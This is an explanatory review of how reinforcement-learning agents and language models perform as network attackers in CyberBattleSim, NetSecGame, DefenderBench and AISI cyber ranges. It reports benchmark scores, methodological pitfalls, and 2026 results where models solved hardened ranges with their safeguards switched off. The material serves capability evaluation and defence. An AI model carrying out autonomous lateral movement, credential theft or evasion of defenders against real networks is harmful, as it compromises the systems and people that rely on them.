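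Earlier work had given some evidence that the form of the input matters. Janisch's team compared a conventional neural network, which has a fixed place in the input for each host, with one that applies the same calculation to every host. The two did about equally well on the kinds of computer network they were trained on, but the second did better on new ones.

Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, first used learning agents to predict attack paths, the sequences of nodes that an intruder compromises, because existing methods depend largely on human expertise or established rules of thumb. The follow-up, *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025), introduced the continuous spaces so that one agent could work across different networks and sets of vulnerabilities without retraining.

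Held-out generated networks are a harder test than chains of different lengths, but the same generator makes the training and test networks, so they share its assumptions. One assumption is that Shodan data describe a company's internal network. Shodan covers machines exposed to the internet, while lateral movement mostly involves machines that are not. The program also treats access through credentials much like any other lateral movement, and the new action has no field for a credential, so an agent no longer has to connect stealing a password with using it later. The exploits are also still simulated.

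### Common pitfalls and advice for better environments

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, and checked each for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two. The average was 5.8 including partial cases, and about 3.0 counting only pitfalls the reviewers marked as fully present. The most common problem, at least partly present in 71.2% of papers, was ending training without showing that the agent's behaviour had settled. The papers cover topics from malware to web security, and the review left out studies that train several agents together, so these figures aren't an error rate for CyberBattleSim research.

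Some of the pitfalls apply to CyberBattleSim. One is making assumptions that would prevent real use, and the reviewers' example is defending a network represented as an abstract graph. Another is training against an opponent that never changes. In MiniCAGE, a defender trained against an attacker that went straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against one that tried to compromise the whole network along the way. Training against both attackers improved the second score to −79.2 but worsened the first to −40.2. Attackers trained only against CyberBattleSim's scripted defender face the same risk.

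Results in reinforcement learning vary from one training run to the next, so McFadden's team recommended at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims. Shashkov and colleagues trained one network per method. Kunz and colleagues based their 95% intervals on repeated tests of a saved agent, so the intervals don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

It is also hard to tell how much of the 320 points scored by Kunz's trained attackers came from learning and how much from the environment. The extension replaces invalid actions with random ones, which can earn points too. The published random score doesn't show how many, because it comes from episodes that ended after about 140 steps. Running a random attacker for full episodes of 2,000 steps on an undefended network would provide that baseline.

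Unclear specification was at least partly present in 59.1% of the reviewed papers. It is less of a concern for CyberBattleSim, whose code is public, so anyone can check the rules and rewards.

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) set out practical advice from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists. They recommended starting with the smallest version of a problem that preserves its essential decisions, then adding realism step by step. CyberBattleSim can serve as that first version. But they also considered it critical to check a simple simulation against real or emulated systems, and CyberBattleSim doesn't come with an emulator.

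Much of their other advice would require changes to the simulator or its extensions. They wanted defenders to see only what monitoring tools could report, not "magic" information such as a list of compromised hosts. They also asked for realistic users, actions of varying length and attackers that change their strategy. Even environments built with transfer in mind need a lot of work. A British defence programme had some success moving an agent from its PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, a system of virtual machines and physical hardware, but only after significant engineering effort.

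## Language models as attackers, and what their scores say about cyber capability

A large language model learns a good deal about passwords and operating systems from its training text, whereas an attacker trained by reinforcement learning starts with no information about either. Researchers can therefore describe the simulated network to a language model in words and ask for its next action, without first training it in the simulator.

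### GPT-4 on the chain network

*Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukàš and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, as an attacker in CyberBattleSim. At every step, a program sent the model a prompt with five parts: instructions, an example of each kind of action, a list of recent actions, a description of what the attacker knew about the network, and the rules with a request for the best next action. The program carried out the model's choice in the simulator and built the next prompt from the result. GPT-4 retained nothing between episodes.

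In early trials, the model sometimes found every node except the last, reported success and would not search further. The team solved this by writing in the prompt that the network had more than 20 computers, although it had 12. They found this fix by watching the model fail on the same network they used for the test.

Each attacker then played ten episodes of up to 100 steps:

| Attacker | Episodes won | Average steps | Average reward |
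|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, trained for 50 episodes | 100% | 22.3 | 6,154.2 |
| GPT-4, no training in the simulator | 100% | 31.0 | 6,160.7 |
| Random | 0% | 100.0 | −727.0 |
| Random, but uses any credential it finds | 0% | 100.0 | −998.3 |

GPT-4 came within nine steps of the shortest possible route without any practice. Rigaki and colleagues contrasted this with reinforcement learning agents that need thousands or millions of training episodes. But on this network, the deep Q-learning attacker played almost perfectly after only 50 training episodes, or at most 5,000 actions. GPT-4 also earned slightly more than the 6,154 points of reward available on the shortest route, so some of its detours must have added reward. It ranks first among the attackers by reward and second by steps.

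### NetSecGame

The same team built a simulator, NetSecGame, because it considered existing ones unrealistic. Intruders rarely want to take over most of a network, for instance. In NetSecGame, the attacker has to find a particular piece of data and send it to a server on the internet. Addresses and the location of the data change between episodes, so a language model can't succeed by repeating a known route. The small version has five servers and one client machine, and the full version has five of each.

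NetSecGame also has an optional defender that sees every action. If the attacker uses one type of action too often or too many times in a row, each further use risks detection, which ends the episode.

For these tests, GPT-4 received two prompts per step, a method called ReAct. The first asked it to list the items it knew about and what it could do with each, and the second asked for an action. This method helped the older GPT-3.5, which tended to get stuck repeating itself, win a third of its episodes, compared with none using a single prompt. GPT-4 won every episode of the small version with either method, although OpenAI's usage limits cut short two of its single-prompt runs.

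The table gives the share of episodes won with a limit of 60 steps:

| Attacker | Small, no defender | Small, defender | Full, no defender | Full, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with two prompts | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Tabular Q-learning, 50,000 training episodes | 67.4% | 78.0% | 58.7% | 71.0% |
| Random, never repeats an action | 54.8% | 16.3% | 41.3% | 9.6% |
| Random | 13.2% | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.2% |

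Without a defender, GPT-4 was clearly the best attacker and about as efficient as people. Eight volunteers played a total of 22 games of the small version and needed 17.7 moves on average. GPT-4 needed about 16.9, judging by its average reward. The team called the human test informal, and the volunteers could learn from earlier games.

Adding the defender changed the ranking in the full version, where the trained Q-learning attacker then won more often than GPT-4. Rigaki and colleagues suggested that Q-learning had learned to avoid repetition after being caught. GPT-4's prompt contained no advice on avoiding the defender, and the model sometimes scanned every machine in turn, a pattern this defender is designed to detect. In the small version with a defender, GPT-4's lead over Q-learning is too small to be strong evidence, because GPT-4 played only 30 episodes per setting.

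### DefenderBench

Microsoft returned to CyberBattleSim in *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on attack, defence and knowledge of security, and uses the simulator for the attack part. William Blum, who signed the simulator's original announcement, is a co-author.

The team turned the simulator into a text game. The model receives a structured description of the nodes discovered so far and outputs a command for one of the simulator's three kinds of action. Its input also includes the full history of its actions and their results, so it can use a password found much earlier.

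Each episode lasted up to 100 steps, and the team reported averages over five runs. The team used "winning rate" to mean the share of nodes owned at the end, whereas Rigaki and colleagues used a similar term for the share of episodes won. A random attacker can therefore score 19.44% on the chain in this study and 0% in theirs.

The table shows some of the models, which were made by Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT and o3), Meta (Llama) and Microsoft (Phi). Step counts are for models that always captured the whole chain.

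| Attacker | Chain | Steps to finish the chain | ToyCTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50.2 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 100% | 43.4 | 76.67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.67% | – | 66.70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 57.3 | 56.67% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90% | – | 46.67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26.5 | 33.33% |
| Random | 19.44% | – | 22.22% |
| o3 | 83.30% | – | 20% |
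| Phi-3.5-mini | 8.33% | – | 16.67% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to fully take over both networks, and it needed 75 steps on average in ToyCTF. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the best models could handle a regular, predictable network but were still limited in irregular ones. That was a fair description of the models of the time, but newer models have since overtaken all of them. No one seems to have published scores for 2026 models on either network.

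### What a winning rate measures

The winning rate evidently includes the node where the attacker starts, since Phi-3.5-mini generally captured nothing on the chain and still scored 8.33%, or one node out of twelve. The random attacker's 19.44% therefore amounts to only 1.3 captured nodes beyond the starting one.

The lowest score in ToyCTF is 16.67%, or one node in six, although the network has ten nodes. The benchmark may use a smaller version of the network, or a complete win may require owning only six nodes. If six are enough, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's perfect score would mean it captured five nodes beyond its starting point instead of nine.

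For the same reason, its 75 steps can't be compared with the 50 or so that Microsoft reported for people playing a capture-the-flag game for the first time. Nobody has shown that the two games end at the same point or count failed commands in the same way. Comparisons on the chain are safer because both studies used twelve nodes and a limit of 100 steps. Llama 3.3 70B took 26.5 steps on it, fewer than GPT-4's 31.0 but more than the trained attacker's 22.3.

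Llama's results also show that a chain score is a poor guide to performance on other networks. Llama finished the chain faster than any other language model in DefenderBench, but its ToyCTF score corresponds to a single captured node. The chain, unlike ToyCTF, has a pattern the model can copy. The history in the prompt soon contains a successful attack on each operating system, and the model only has to repeat it.

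Small differences between models' scores deserve little weight. Adding a sentence that asked the model to think step by step raised GPT-4o's average over the two networks from 56.3% to 73.3%, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 61.1% to 44.5%. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between models. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean poor planning, because a model that refuses to play an attacker or can't keep to the command format scores the same as one that makes bad choices. Caution is therefore needed in interpreting the results for o3, which did well on the chain but scored below the random attacker in ToyCTF.

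High scores raise the opposite concern, that a model may have seen the answers. Microsoft's public repository has contained a solved ToyCTF example for years, and the code for both networks is public too, so a model could have trained on either. There's no direct evidence that any model memorised them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 75 steps when the best route takes about 20, which is evidence against word-for-word recall, but it could still have recognised some names or useful moves. Researchers could test this by renaming the nodes and rearranging the connections, then checking whether scores fall.

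Even without memorisation, the two networks are now of little use for ranking strong models, because once a model owns every node, a better one can't score higher. Models can still improve by taking fewer steps, but only very slightly on the chain, where Llama 3.3 70B took 24 steps in three of its five runs, two more than the minimum.

### Skills the simulator leaves out

A good score in CyberBattleSim is evidence that a model can explore an unfamiliar network, put its actions in a workable order, and use a stolen credential in the right place. These skills are part of lateral movement, but the model never has to find a flaw, write an exploit or operate an attack tool. It also has no reason to act quietly, even with the built-in defender present.

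Other evaluations test some of these abilities directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, CAISI, used ExploitBench to assess the model Kimi K3. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ExploitBench measures whether a model can develop a complete, working exploit for a given vulnerability.

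The missing skills don't necessarily improve together with the ones that the simulator covers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models on separate groups of tasks:

| Task group | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The newer model scored the maximum in two groups but barely improved at evasion. A test of network attacks alone would have shown a six-point gap between the two models, but not their shared weakness at evasion.

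A good plan can also fail in execution. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on two lateral-movement scenarios in an emulated environment, where the model sees the traces its actions leave and adapts. Each scenario is an ordered series of tasks, each with an explicit check, and another language model judges the outcome. The study compared models working without a plan, with a plan they wrote themselves, and with one written by an expert. If a model fails even with the expert's plan, the problem is probably in execution. CyberBattleSim can't separate planning from execution because its simulated attacks only require the model to plan.

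### Cyber ranges in 2026

The main public evidence about current models comes from AISI's cyber ranges. AISI describes them as networks designed by experts, with hosts, services and vulnerabilities arranged into a sequence of attack steps. Like CyberBattleSim, they start once the intruder has access to the network, but the model must carry out each step itself instead of choosing it from a list.

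AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it has about 20 hosts in four subnetworks and that AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, was harder for models to finish.

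That study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that they made more progress when they could use more computing during the attack. Each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. Failing on a small budget, or within DefenderBench's limit of 100 steps, therefore doesn't show that a model is incapable of an attack.

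In later tests, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, making it the first model to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI's shorter tasks were also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview solved the six longest, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt.

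AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a deliberately planted route for the attacker to find, while this one has stronger security controls and no such route. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it without human help in every run they completed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the details:

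| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. Its success rate no longer separates the two strongest models tested, although time and cost still do. Purpose-built ranges can therefore also hit a scoring ceiling, but solving one shows much more capability than solving ToyCTF. Constantin reported that, according to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

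Three conditions limit how far the result applies to attacks on real companies. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may behave differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The absence of defenders matters most for the comparison with CyberBattleSim, because neither test measures whether an attacker can avoid people who are looking for it. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

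Evidence on well-protected systems is also mixed. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, because the two evaluators may set different standards for a hardened network.

The distinction affects how companies classify their models. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", above "High", if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and according to Constantin, AISI said its results supported giving both Astra models the rating.

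A CyberBattleSim score couldn't establish either condition. AISI uses its own ranges, and its accounts of these tests don't mention CyberBattleSim. It is unclear whether any leading laboratory uses it internally.
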